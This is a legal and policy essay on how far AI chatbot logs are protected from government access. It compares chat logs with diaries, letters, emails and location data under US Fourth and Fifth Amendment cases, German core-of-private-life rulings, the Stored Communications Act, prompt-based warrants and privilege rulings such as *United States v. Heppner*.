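Sealed server hardware goes further and tries to keep the provider out while the model is working. The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The server's chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. The user's phone sends a request only if this record matches a public list of approved software, and it encrypts the request so that only that server can open it. The server processes the request in protected memory, returns the answer and deletes the request. The system is meant to prevent even Apple's engineers from gaining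 access. Outside researchers can inspect the published software for hidden ways of copying the data.

With sealed hardware, users don't have to trust the provider's staff or its future owners as much, but they still have to trust the chip's design and hope that nobody finds a flaw in it. A safety classifier could still run inside the protected memory and block a dangerous answer, but the provider's staff couldn't review the conversation. The provider could build in an exception that sends flagged chats to reviewers, but then the chats that users most want to protect would no longer be sealed.

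Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise for business customers, in which data is stored in cloud infrastructure the customer controls while safeguards are still used to detect misuse. The company developed the system with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. It says it didn't stop monitoring because some attackers use stolen business accounts, which are hard to spot without watching for abnormal behaviour. By late November, business customers could keep prompts and replies on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

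A bank can therefore get some control over its chat logs that an individual user can't. Part of the reason is bargaining power, but the system would also be hard to adapt for individuals. If Anthropic detects something alarming in a bank's traffic, the bank has staff who can investigate and an interest in catching a thief who has stolen its password. If an individual held the only copy of her log, the person best placed to investigate a threat would be the one who made it, and she could delete the evidence.

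## How courts treat diaries and private messages

People who want chats to be as private as diaries tend to overestimate how well the law protects diaries. In the United States, police with a warrant can take a diary from a person's bedroom, and prosecutors can read it to a jury. American courts protect private papers less than they did in the 1880s, but they protect phone calls and emails more than they protected phone calls in the 1920s. German courts bar the state entirely from part of a person's private life, but they once let prosecutors use a murder suspect's notes about himself.

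### How American diaries lost their protection

The strongest protection for private papers came from a customs dispute. In 1884 the government tried to confiscate 35 cases of plate glass from importers in New York, accusing them of evading duty. A judge ordered the importers to produce the invoice for an earlier shipment. If they had refused, the law would have treated them as confessing whatever the government said the invoice would prove.

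In *Boyd v. United States* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court order to produce a shipping invoice violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Fifth, which protects people from being compelled to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. The Court saw no real difference between seizing a man's private papers to use against him and forcing him to testify against himself. A diary presumably had at least as much protection as the invoice.

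The justices in *Boyd* reasoned largely from property. The government could seize stolen or smuggled goods because the holder had no right to keep them, but it had no such claim to a person's own papers. Later rulings turned this into the "mere evidence" rule. Even with a warrant, police could take stolen goods, weapons and contraband, but not things useful only as evidence, which would normally have protected a diary.

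The Supreme Court abandoned the rule against seizing items solely as evidence in *Warden v. Hayden* (1967). Police searching a house for an armed robber had found clothes like his in a washing machine, and the Court let prosecutors use them. It reasoned that the Fourth Amendment mainly protects privacy, and that a search for evidence disturbs privacy no more than a search for stolen goods does. That reasoning was sensible for clothing, but the decision also removed the rule that had kept police from seizing diaries. The Court left open whether some items are by their nature off limits to any search.

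The Fifth Amendment argument weakened next, in *Fisher v. United States* (1976). Tax investigators wanted papers that accountants had prepared for taxpayers, who had then given them to their lawyers. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects people from compelled testimony and refused to make it "a general protector of privacy". The accountants had written the papers voluntarily, so the contents weren't compelled testimony. In a footnote, the Court left open the "special problems of privacy" that a demand for a personal diary might raise.

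Justice William Brennan, who had written the opinion in *Hayden*, agreed with the result but feared the consequences of the reasoning. He called a person's papers "little more than an extension of his person" and saw no principle that protected what someone kept in her head but let the government demand the same thing written on a scrap of paper. If the law drew that line, he warned, people would write down their thoughts at their peril.

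In *United States v. Doe* (1984), a grand jury investigating corruption demanded records from a man who owned several businesses. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment did not protect the contents of the records, because he had written them voluntarily. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that the amendment gives "absolutely no protection for the contents of private papers of any kind". Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed that the case had decided this, since business records raise less concern about privacy than personal diaries do. Both justices wrote separately from the majority, so neither view became the Court's ruling.

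O'Connor's view follows more naturally from the reasoning in *Fisher* and *Doe*. People almost always keep diaries voluntarily, so a rule that depends on whether someone forced the author to write will hardly ever protect a diary. Marshall better explained why people care about diaries, but he needed a different constitutional rule to protect them.

### The right not to hand a diary over

A diarist still has a narrower protection when the government orders her to produce the diary. If a prosecutor demands every notebook in which she has written about her boss, she admits by handing one over that it exists, that she has it and that she believes it is what the prosecutor asked for. The Supreme Court recognised in *Fisher* that this could be testimony, and in *Doe* the businessman could refuse to produce his records for that reason, even though their contents had no protection.

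This right depends on how much the government already knows. In *Fisher*, the existence and location of the accountants' papers were a "foregone conclusion", so the taxpayers would have told the government almost nothing by producing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection for Acts of Production* (2004) notes that the two people who had successfully claimed the protection in the Supreme Court had both faced sweeping demands for documents. They were the businessman in *Doe* and Webster Hubbell, a former Justice Department official. Hubbell produced thousands of pages under a grant of immunity, and prosecutors used those pages to build a new case against him. In 2000, the Court held that they could not.

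Will (1994), in *Dear Diary--Can You Be Used Against Me?*, argues that this approach protects truly intimate diaries better than a rule about their contents would. The argument has some merit because investigators will struggle to demand a notebook that nobody knows about. But if the diarist's husband tells them about a green notebook beside the bed, she loses much of her protection, even though its contents are just as intimate.

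A diarist can't use the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination to resist a search warrant, because the police take the diary themselves and she doesn't have to produce anything. FBI agents found the journals of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", when they searched his Montana cabin with a warrant in 1996. Mello and Perkins, in *Ted Kaczynski's Diary*, connect his case with the gap between the Fourth and Fifth Amendments and with the fate of *Boyd v. United States*. A warrant requires probable cause, a description of what the police are looking for, and a judge's approval. These requirements guard against rummaging, but a diary has no general exemption once the police meet them.

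### Senator Packwood's diary

Bob Packwood, a Republican senator from Oregon, had kept a diary since 1969, and it ran to more than 8,000 pages. In 1992 the Senate Ethics Committee began investigating allegations that he had made unwanted sexual advances to women and tried to intimidate his accusers. According to Will, Packwood revealed the diary himself by offering information from it when he gave evidence. He agreed to let the committee examine it, but ended the arrangement when the committee asked for material beyond its original inquiry.

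In October 1993, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics subpoenaed Senator Packwood's diary entries from 1989 onwards, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Senate Select Committee on Ethics v. Packwood* (1994). The Senate voted 94 to 6 to seek a court order enforcing the subpoena. Deseret News' *Judge wants diaries turned over to court* (1993) reports that Packwood's former secretary then claimed Packwood had altered some of the tapes from which his diary was transcribed. Packwood objected that the subpoena violated his privacy and his right not to incriminate himself.

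On 24 January 1994, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Senator Bob Packwood to hand over his diary entries. The Independent reported that the judge acknowledged that they were personal and private. But he held that the Fifth Amendment does not protect the contents of any personal papers. Under the Fourth Amendment, he found that the importance of the Senate's inquiry outweighed Packwood's privacy.

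Packwood asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order while he appealed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist refused in *Packwood v. Senate Select Committee on Ethics* (1994), partly because the evidence of tampering very likely made all the requested entries relevant. He also noted that the Court had just declined to hear another case about whether *Boyd* still protected private papers. He was predicting that his colleagues wouldn't take the case Packwood brought, so his order did not settle the dispute between O'Connor and Marshall, and Will found that lower courts were still divided on it.

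Packwood dropped his appeal on 15 March, citing legal bills of more than $1 million. He said it frightened him that the government could now seize the "private thoughts, hopes, dreams and despairs of all our citizens". In September 1995 the Senate Select Committee on Ethics recommended his expulsion in its *Resolution for Disciplinary Action*, and he resigned.

His fear was reasonable, though the change he described had mostly happened by 1976. His case was also a poor test of what a more careful diarist could withhold. He had told the committee about the diary and relied on it himself, so he had already revealed most of what he would have admitted by producing it. The allegations of tampering did not make the entries any less intimate, but they gave the committee a much stronger reason to read them.

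### The German core of private life

German courts can exclude some evidence however much investigators need it. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free personal development protect a core of private life that the state may not enter, even for overriding public interests. Outside that core, the state may intrude if it has a good enough reason, so the seriousness of the suspected crime matters. In 1964 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, refused to let prosecutors use a woman's diary to convict her of perjury.

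In its *Order of the Second Senate of 14 September 1989* (1989), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court split four to four over whether courts could use a murder defendant's diary-like notes as evidence. He had written the notes before the killing, about his psychological troubles and his struggle with violent urges. The trial court in Dortmund used them, and the Federal Court of Justice allowed this, so he complained to the Constitutional Court.

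Four judges thought the notes fell outside the core. They reasoned that by writing his thoughts down, he had released them from the inner sphere that he alone controlled and risked others reading them. They also thought the notes bore closely on a very serious crime, since they could help a court understand how it came about and how far he was to blame. The other four saw the notes as a man's conversation with himself, which remained part of the core even though he had written it down. They pointed out that he had not described a plan for the killing or the killing itself. Under the court's rules, it could not find a violation on a tied vote, so the prosecution's use of the notes stood.

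German courts have given more protection to people talking to themselves than to diaries. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a murder case in which police had bugged the suspect's hospital room. While alone there, he said that he should have shot the other man in the head. The court held that prosecutors could not use the recording, because he was talking to himself in a place where he could expect to be alone.

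In 2011 the same court extended this protection to a man talking to himself in his car. Police investigating his wife's disappearance had recorded him as he drove, and a court in Cologne had used the recordings to convict him and two relatives. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the convictions and barred the recordings as evidence against all three. A car doesn't have a home's constitutional protection, so the court based its ruling on the nature of the speech.

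The judges considered talking to oneself very close to thinking because the speaker is addressing nobody and may hardly notice that he is speaking aloud, and because the words vanish once spoken. People usually write notes deliberately, and the notes remain where others can find them. This difference helps explain why talking to oneself received absolute protection when four judges had earlier denied it to writing.

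Writing is more permanent than speech, but that doesn't show it is further from thought. Many people work out what they think by writing it down, as Richards and McCarthy-Jones both argue, and some can't do it any other way. The spoken words were also permanent by the time the courts heard them, because the police had recorded them. The four judges who would have excluded the notes seem to have had the better argument, at least for notes that only explore a feeling. A notebook listing the times when a victim leaves home is different, and German law does not treat the planning of crimes as part of the protected core.

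An American court would probably have admitted both recordings if the police had obtained the proper warrants. In *Fisher*, the Supreme Court noted that the government may, with appropriate safeguards, overhear and use private incriminating statements that nobody compelled the speaker to make.

Diaries are not generally secret in Germany. Prosecutors seized a banker's diaries in a tax investigation, and a newspaper printed passages from them. In 2023 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled that the newspaper could quote them.

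### Sealed letters, telephone calls and the reasonable-expectation test

In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), the Supreme Court said that the Constitution protects sealed letters even after they leave the sender's control. Officials need a warrant to open one, just as they would if it were still in the sender's home, but they may examine the outside of the envelope. Postal workers could easily open a letter, but the Court didn't think this gave the government a right to do so.

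In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court decided that federal agents had not conducted a search when they tapped a bootlegger's phone lines, because they had neither entered his property nor taken any physical thing. For almost forty years afterward, the Fourth Amendment protected letters more than phone calls, regardless of how private the contents were.

The Court changed its approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public phone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz passing on bets. The Court held that this was a search that required a warrant. It said that the amendment "protects people, not places", and that Katz, who had shut the door behind him, was entitled to assume he wasn't broadcasting his words to the world.

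Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion supplied the test for a reasonable expectation of privacy. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. The first condition concerns what the person predicted would happen, while the second is closer to what they were entitled to expect. Judges applying the second condition often ask instead how likely it was that someone would look or listen.

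The test did not replace the older protection for property. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that a search also occurs when the government physically intrudes on a protected area to obtain information. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, cited in *A Liberal House Divided* (2005), goes further, arguing that the Court relies on property more than privacy in many cases. An officer who walks into a bedroom to read a notebook conducts a search under either approach. Records held by a company are a harder case, because the police may be able to get them without going near the person they concern.

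### Records held by somebody else

The Court decided *United States v. Miller* (1976) on the same day as *Fisher*. Investigators had used subpoenas to get a suspected whiskey distiller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It said that anyone who reveals his affairs to another person takes the risk that this person will pass them to the government, even if he reveals them in confidence and for a limited purpose.

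Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to somebody else loses Fourth Amendment protection for it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A robbery victim had received threatening calls, and police had the phone company record the numbers a suspect dialled from home. The Court held that this was not a search, because callers know the company needs the numbers to connect them. The contents of calls remained protected under *Katz v. United States* (1967), much as a letter is protected inside its envelope.

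Justice Marshall objected in *Smith* that people don't volunteer information to the phone company if they can't practically live without a phone. He also rejected the idea that privacy is all or nothing, because a person can tell a bank or a phone company something for one purpose without agreeing that anyone else may have it. Nissenbaum later developed a similar idea into a full theory, contextual integrity.

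When Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, a Senate report warned that data held by a computer company might have no constitutional protection. The Act limits when certain communications companies can disclose what they store and sets the legal process, from a subpoena to a warrant, that the government needs to obtain it. Originally, the Act let the government get many older emails without a warrant.

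In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make an internet provider hand over the contents of a customer's emails, and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed otherwise. The government had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his provider without a warrant. The court compared email to letters and phone calls. It reasoned that customers keep some privacy against the police even if the provider can access their emails in some circumstances, just as hotel guests do even though cleaners can enter their rooms. The court still allowed the emails as evidence against Warshak because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

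The *Warshak* judges distinguished *Miller* by whom the information was meant for. A bank customer gives information to the bank so that the bank can use it, whereas Warshak's provider only carried messages meant for other people. The judges added that a provider's terms might defeat a user's expectation of privacy, for instance if the provider stated that it would audit, inspect and monitor emails. This again raises the problem that people could lose privacy protection merely because someone announced that they would be monitored. *Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states, but large email companies came to demand warrants everywhere.

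The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone companies with a court order that required less than probable cause. The Court held, five to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. A phone creates them merely by being on. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court called phones "indispensable to participation in modern society". The Court also relied on how much the records reveal about a person's family, politics, religion and sex life.

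The majority called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place. (The Court took up phone location again in 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*.) Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented in *Carpenter* but wanted to abandon the doctrine. He suggested that people may keep a property interest in what they entrust to others, as they do when leaving a car with a valet or a letter with the post office. That approach would suit a diary stored online well, because it doesn't depend on what the writer expects the storage company to do.

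### The friend who tells

The Fourth Amendment does not stop the recipient of a message from disclosing it to the government. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Teamsters' leader Jimmy Hoffa talked about bribing jurors in front of Edward Partin, a union official he trusted, who was reporting to federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a wrongdoer's mistaken belief that someone he confides in will keep quiet. Hoffa had let Partin into his hotel suite and spoken freely, so the government had not broken in to hear him.

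The Court extended this false-friend rule to a friend wearing a hidden transmitter in *United States v. White* (1971). Four justices reasoned that the speaker runs the same risk whether the informer writes down the conversation afterwards or broadcasts it to agents nearby. Justice Harlan, who had formulated the reasonable-expectation test, disagreed. He thought people would speak much less freely if any companion might be transmitting their words to the police. He also warned his colleagues against listing the risks people take without asking whether the law should impose them.

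The rule that a confidant may repeat what she is told is hard to avoid. A friend who hears about a planned arson must be free to tell someone, and a law that silenced her would give the speaker control over her conscience. *Miller* relied on this rule, but the rule makes less sense there. Partin chose to talk, whereas Miller's banks handed over his records because the government told them to. A confidant's freedom to reveal a secret doesn't show that the government should be able to demand it from anyone who holds it.

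In *State v. Hinton* (2014), police in Washington State had taken a drug suspect's phone. A detective read Shawn Hinton's messages on it, replied as though he were the phone's owner and arranged a meeting, where officers arrested Hinton. The state's supreme court held that Hinton had kept a privacy interest in the conversation under the state constitution, because he had accepted the risk that his contact might betray him, but not the risk that police would take his contact's place. Other courts have held that senders lose their expectation of privacy once a text arrives. The Washington court's view seems to better reflect the risks people accept when they text a friend.

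### The sentence about the car in a notebook and in a text

Suppose a woman writes in a notebook, "Some nights I think about setting fire to my boss's car," and the car later burns. Under *Boyd*, detectives could not have obtained the notebook. Today, if they learn that she had been furious with her boss, they can ask a judge for a warrant to search her home for writings about him or the fire. Prosecutors can then offer the sentence as evidence of motive. Her lawyer can argue that she was only venting, but after *Hayden* and *Fisher* she has little chance of excluding the sentence merely because it is private.

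If the detectives send her a subpoena instead, she may be able to refuse under *Doe*, provided they don't already know the notebook exists. If her husband finds it and takes it to the police on his own initiative, the Fourth Amendment won't protect her. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals had taken a man's papers and passed them to the government, and the Court held that the amendment restrains only the government.

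In Germany, the four judges who thought the murder suspect's notes belonged to the core would presumably exclude her sentence too, because it describes a feeling and contains no plan. Judges who shared the other four's view would consider how serious the crime was and how closely the sentence related to it. Burning an empty car is a much weaker reason to read someone's diary than murder is. If the police had instead recorded her muttering the words alone in her kitchen, the recording would be inadmissible under the 2005 and 2011 rulings.

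If someone texted a friend, American police would generally need a warrant to get the message's contents from any company that still held them, on the reasoning of *Katz* and *Warshak*. Under *Smith*, police could find out without a warrant whom the sender had texted and when. But the friend can show police the message, and if the friend refuses, a court can order the friend to produce it or testify about it.

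German law can treat conversations between people who trust each other deeply as part of the core of private life, so police who intercept a text to a close friend might not be able to use it. A German court could still call the friend as a witness, because friends, unlike close relatives, have no general right to refuse to testify. American law similarly protects confidential communications between spouses, and this privilege would usually keep the same text out of court if it had been sent to a husband or wife.

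## How courts treat chat logs

If the woman had typed her sentence about the boss's car into ChatGPT and the car later burned, detectives could ask OpenAI for it or look for it on her phone, which is often easier. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which a suspect gave police a passcode and agreed to a search, and officers found chats about the consequences of smashing windscreens. In a prosecution over wildfires in Los Angeles, the government alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT, "Are you at fault if a fire is [lit] because of your cigarettes". *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that by August 2026 The Washington Post had found at least 12 US cases in two years that involved chatbot histories.

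Police generally need a warrant or the owner's consent to search a phone, much as they would to search a notebook in a bedroom. If they go to the provider instead, the law depends on whether the provider counts as a carrier or a recipient of the user's words. An email host carries words meant for somebody else, so police need a warrant to get them under *Warshak*. Under *Miller*, customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over a bank's records, because the bank receives their information in order to use it. A chatbot provider stores users' words as an email host does, but it also acts on them as a bank does. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chats.

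### *Chatrie v. United States*

The best guide so far is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which did not involve AI. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company find the phones that were near a place at a particular time. Google searched its records from Location History, an optional service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. It gave the police anonymised data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery, then a longer record for nine of them, and finally the names of three. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

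On 29 June 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search when they obtained his location data. The government had argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that the Fourth Amendment makes no exception for short periods.

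The government also argued that Chatrie had given up any claim to privacy by letting Google collect the data. Kagan answered that this was not sharing as people normally understand it, because Chatrie had not wanted "a third party to see or use it". Google had the data because he used an ordinary service on his phone. She also compared Location History to a "personal journal", which users consult and can edit. In her view, it resembled emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

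The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory, because a court can still admit the evidence if officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains this exception.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but on property grounds. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete his records, his agreement with Google called them "your" information, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. Gorsuch therefore counted the records among the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. Google's right to use the data for some purposes did not change this, just as tenants have Fourth Amendment rights in homes they don't own.

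Gorsuch also complained that nobody knows whether the reasonable-expectation test concerns the privacy people do expect (a predictive expectation) or the privacy they should expect (a normative one). He thought the Court was the wrong body to judge either. His own approach avoids this problem but assumes that people have property rights in their data, which the privacy scholar Daniel Solove doubts (TeachPrivacy, 2026).

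Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a customer's trips, recommends places to visit and uses the record for advertising. He argued that a nineteenth-century customer could not have invoked the Fourth Amendment if a grand jury demanded that record. Alito also imagined that Chatrie had written a private memoir about his crimes. He thought Chatrie would have no Fourth Amendment claim if police asked the memoir's proofreader whether Chatrie had been at the credit union.

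A chatbot is comparable to a proofreader because people ask it to improve their writing, but police seek information from the two differently. A proofreader who answers a detective's question has chosen to talk, like the false friend in *Hoffa*. When police serve a demand on OpenAI, they want the writing itself, and the company must respond whether or not it wants to help.

### Whether the ruling covers chats

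A chat is more like a personal journal than location data is. The Google records in *Chatrie* were coordinates that a phone produced in the background, whereas a chat contains sentences the user composed and may reread. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), by the lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski, combines *Warshak*, which protects the content people entrust to a provider, with *Chatrie*, which weakens the government's reply that they gave up their privacy by sharing it.

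The main difficulty is that people type chats on purpose. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a two-part test of how sensitive the data is and whether the customer handed it over so that the company could control and use it. Many chats are plainly sensitive, but a user wants the provider's system to use her words, because otherwise she won't get an answer. Prosecutors can argue that this is sharing in the normal sense.

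Deliberately typing a message to a chatbot can't be enough to remove its protection. Kagan pointed out that people also choose to send emails, upload photos and add calendar entries, and she treated these as ordinary uses of a phone. Prosecutors have a better argument in the user's wish for a reply, since an email host can deliver a message without processing its meaning. Yet people who write in Google Docs may want the software to correct their grammar, and documents were among Kagan's examples of private material. The woman with the grudge wants software to process her sentence, but she probably doesn't want anyone at OpenAI to know about her boss.

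Chatrie won even though Google used Location History to improve its apps and, as Alito noted, to target advertising. By the same reasoning, a provider's right to train on chats shouldn't by itself defeat the user's claim against the police.

The provider's warnings may matter more. The *Warshak* judges did not rule out that a company's terms could defeat its customers' expectation of privacy, and chatbot providers tell users that they monitor chats. Google had also told users that it might share their location with law enforcement, but Kagan gave more weight to the screen where people turned the service on. That screen did not mention how precise the data would be or that the government might get it.

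Perversely, this could mean that a clear warning inside the chat, which fairness seems to require, weakens users' constitutional claim, while a warning left in the provider's terms preserves it. Judges can avoid this by distinguishing the privacy users predict they will have from the privacy they are entitled to.

Some legal authority weighs against privacy protection for chat logs. Alito wrote that Google search histories fall squarely within the third-party doctrine and that the majority had not ostensibly changed this. Fallon reports that in 2025, before *Chatrie*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Many of the chats in a typical log are little more than search queries.

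Much of the enthusiasm for extending *Chatrie* comes from people with a stake in its success. *Chatrie v. United States*, a guide from NACDL, the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, advises lawyers to use the decision to protect AI chats. Just Security calls the decision "narrow and incremental" and notes that the Court still has not fully explained why bank records differ from location records. Solove similarly objects that bank accounts and telephones were also indispensable when the Court refused to protect records of them.

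Kagan's reasons nevertheless favour requiring a warrant for the text of a chat. It would be odd to protect a list of the places someone visited but not their own account of why they went. But lower courts may take longer to agree. Before the *Chatrie* ruling, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn observed in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that many of them had read *Carpenter* narrowly, and she doubted that *Chatrie* would settle the law for AI.

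### Whether prompts are "contents" under the Stored Communications Act

Even if the Fourth Amendment doesn't require police to get a warrant, the Stored Communications Act may. It protects the "contents" of electronic communications, defined as information about their substance or meaning. But prosecutors could argue that a chatbot prompt isn't a communication, because the user isn't writing to another person.

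Stephanie Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado, who used to direct Google's work with law enforcement, reject that argument. In a passage reproduced in Stanford course slides, they say Congress defined electronic communications broadly enough to include data that people upload for their own use, so a prompt counts as contents even if no other person receives it. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though a computer is at the other end. She thinks the chatbot's replies are contents too.

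Pell, Salgado and Pfefferkorn all made these arguments in March 2026, before *Chatrie*. The ruling doesn't undercut them, because they concern the meaning of a statute. The arguments also seem right about the statute's wording. If the woman had saved the sentence about the car in an online notes app, nobody would think it wasn't content just because she was its only reader.

Pell and Salgado (2026) write in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that, under some interpretations of the Act, the government can obtain content without a warrant if it is more than 180 days old or the user has already accessed it. A chat from last winter could then have less statutory protection than one from last week. Pell and Salgado propose requiring a warrant for all content and giving defendants a right to exclude evidence that the government obtained in breach of that rule. A bipartisan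 bill described by The Washington Stand would also abolish the 180-day rule.

Another risk is that courts will decide the Act doesn't cover chatbot companies. In 2024, a California appeal court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act's ban on disclosure because they could use their customers' content for their own business purposes. Pell and Salgado warned in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (2024) that the decision upset decades of understanding about how the Act protects users. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case. The same reasoning would exclude most chatbot providers, since they usually reserve the right to train on chats.

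Federal investigators have so far acted as though they need a warrant for chat logs. The FBI used one to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, even though xAI's policy does not rule out accepting a subpoena. OpenAI also requires a warrant for content, so users already have much of the protection that courts might eventually give them, but some of it depends on company policy.

The Act also limits what private litigants can demand from a provider, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains, although chats can still be discoverable in a civil case. If the boss sued the woman over his car, his lawyer might do better to demand the chats from her than from OpenAI. (The Act has a separate exception for emergencies.)

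ZwillGen (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, thinks that after *Chatrie* the government may also need a warrant for some data that the Act classes as non-content but that is as sensitive as content. A less demanding court order used to be enough for this data.

### Warrants that start from a prompt

In 2025, federal agents were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. They knew only his username, but he had told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had shared its reply. The agents used these details to obtain a warrant for user data from OpenAI. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) called it the first known federal warrant of this kind.

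The warrant identified the account by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, entered on about 18 April 2025, and ChatGPT's replies. It demanded the user's name, login records, IP addresses and other identifying information. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect. The agent's affidavit cited the Stored Communications Act, which is some evidence that the government accepts that the Act applies to chatbots, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the citations from a template.

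The ChatGPT warrant sought the identity of a person who had typed a known prompt, whereas most warrants seek evidence about a known suspect. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) still considers it properly limited, because the agents already had reason to suspect whoever entered the prompt, and ChatGPT's replies were long and distinctive enough that the agents were unlikely to identify the wrong account.

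The same method becomes more troubling when the prompt is common. Suppose police investigating the burnt car had no suspect and ordered OpenAI to identify everyone in the city who had discussed setting fire to a car in the previous month. The list might include the arsonist, but it might also include the woman who was only venting, a novelist, a worried insurance customer and someone whose own car had burned. Each could have to explain a private conversation to a detective.

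Police have made similar demands for Google searches. In 2023, the US Justice Department used a warrant to seek the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the investigation but resisted this one, calling it "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

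Courts disagree about geofence and search-term warrants. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that geofence warrants were unconstitutional general warrants, which let officials search without a particular target. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), a case about a fatal house fire, the Colorado Supreme Court found that people have a privacy interest in their search histories under the state constitution. It also held that judges must examine search-term warrants with "scrupulous exactitude", because searches involve free expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski argue that this concern applies more strongly to chatbot prompts, which often contain whole paragraphs of reasoning.

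*Chatrie* left the matter open. Chatrie's lawyers compared the search of Google's database to opening every safe-deposit box in a bank because one might contain contraband. Applied to chat logs, the comparison assumes that software scanning everyone's chats is a search in the same sense as a police officer opening everyone's boxes. A defender of these warrants could reply that nobody sees the chats that don't match. That lessens the intrusion, but the government has still ordered a company to check millions of people's conversations. People whose chats do match also lose their privacy before anybody has a reason to suspect them individually.

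These warrants can quickly become routine. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A chatbot provider that keeps readable logs can't make that claim. OpenAI requires requests to identify accounts unambiguously, but Pfefferkorn asks how it will apply that rule when a prompt matches many people.

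Even ordinary warrants may protect users less than they seem to. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications and took a median of three minutes to review one. The EFF, a digital rights group that compares chat logs to handwritten diaries, therefore also wants companies to fight bulk demands in court and to notify users in time for them to object.

### Why a chat can need a warrant and still not be privileged

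After learning that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation, Bradley Heppner, a former finance executive, used a public version of Claude to prepare reports on possible defences. His lawyers had not asked him to do so. FBI agents later searched his home with a warrant and seized 31 documents recording these exchanges, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Heppner argued that the documents were protected by attorney-client privilege and by the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation.

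In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected Heppner's claims in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine protected his chats with Claude. The privilege claim failed because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect his words and disclose them to others, including the authorities. The law firm O'Melveny explains that the work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude.

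The agents had a warrant, but that didn't settle the privilege claim. A warrant allows the government to obtain the words, but privilege can still keep them out of a trial. Most diaries are protected by the warrant requirement but not by privilege.

| | Fourth Amendment | Stored Communications Act | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | The government | Providers, and the government when it seeks data from them | Courts and the parties to a case |
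| What it does | Usually requires a warrant for a search | Limits a provider's disclosures and sets the legal process for demanding data | Keeps certain communications out of evidence |
| Notebook at home | Protected | Not covered | Normally not privileged |
| Chat held by a provider | Probably protected after *Chatrie* | Probably covered | Normally not privileged |

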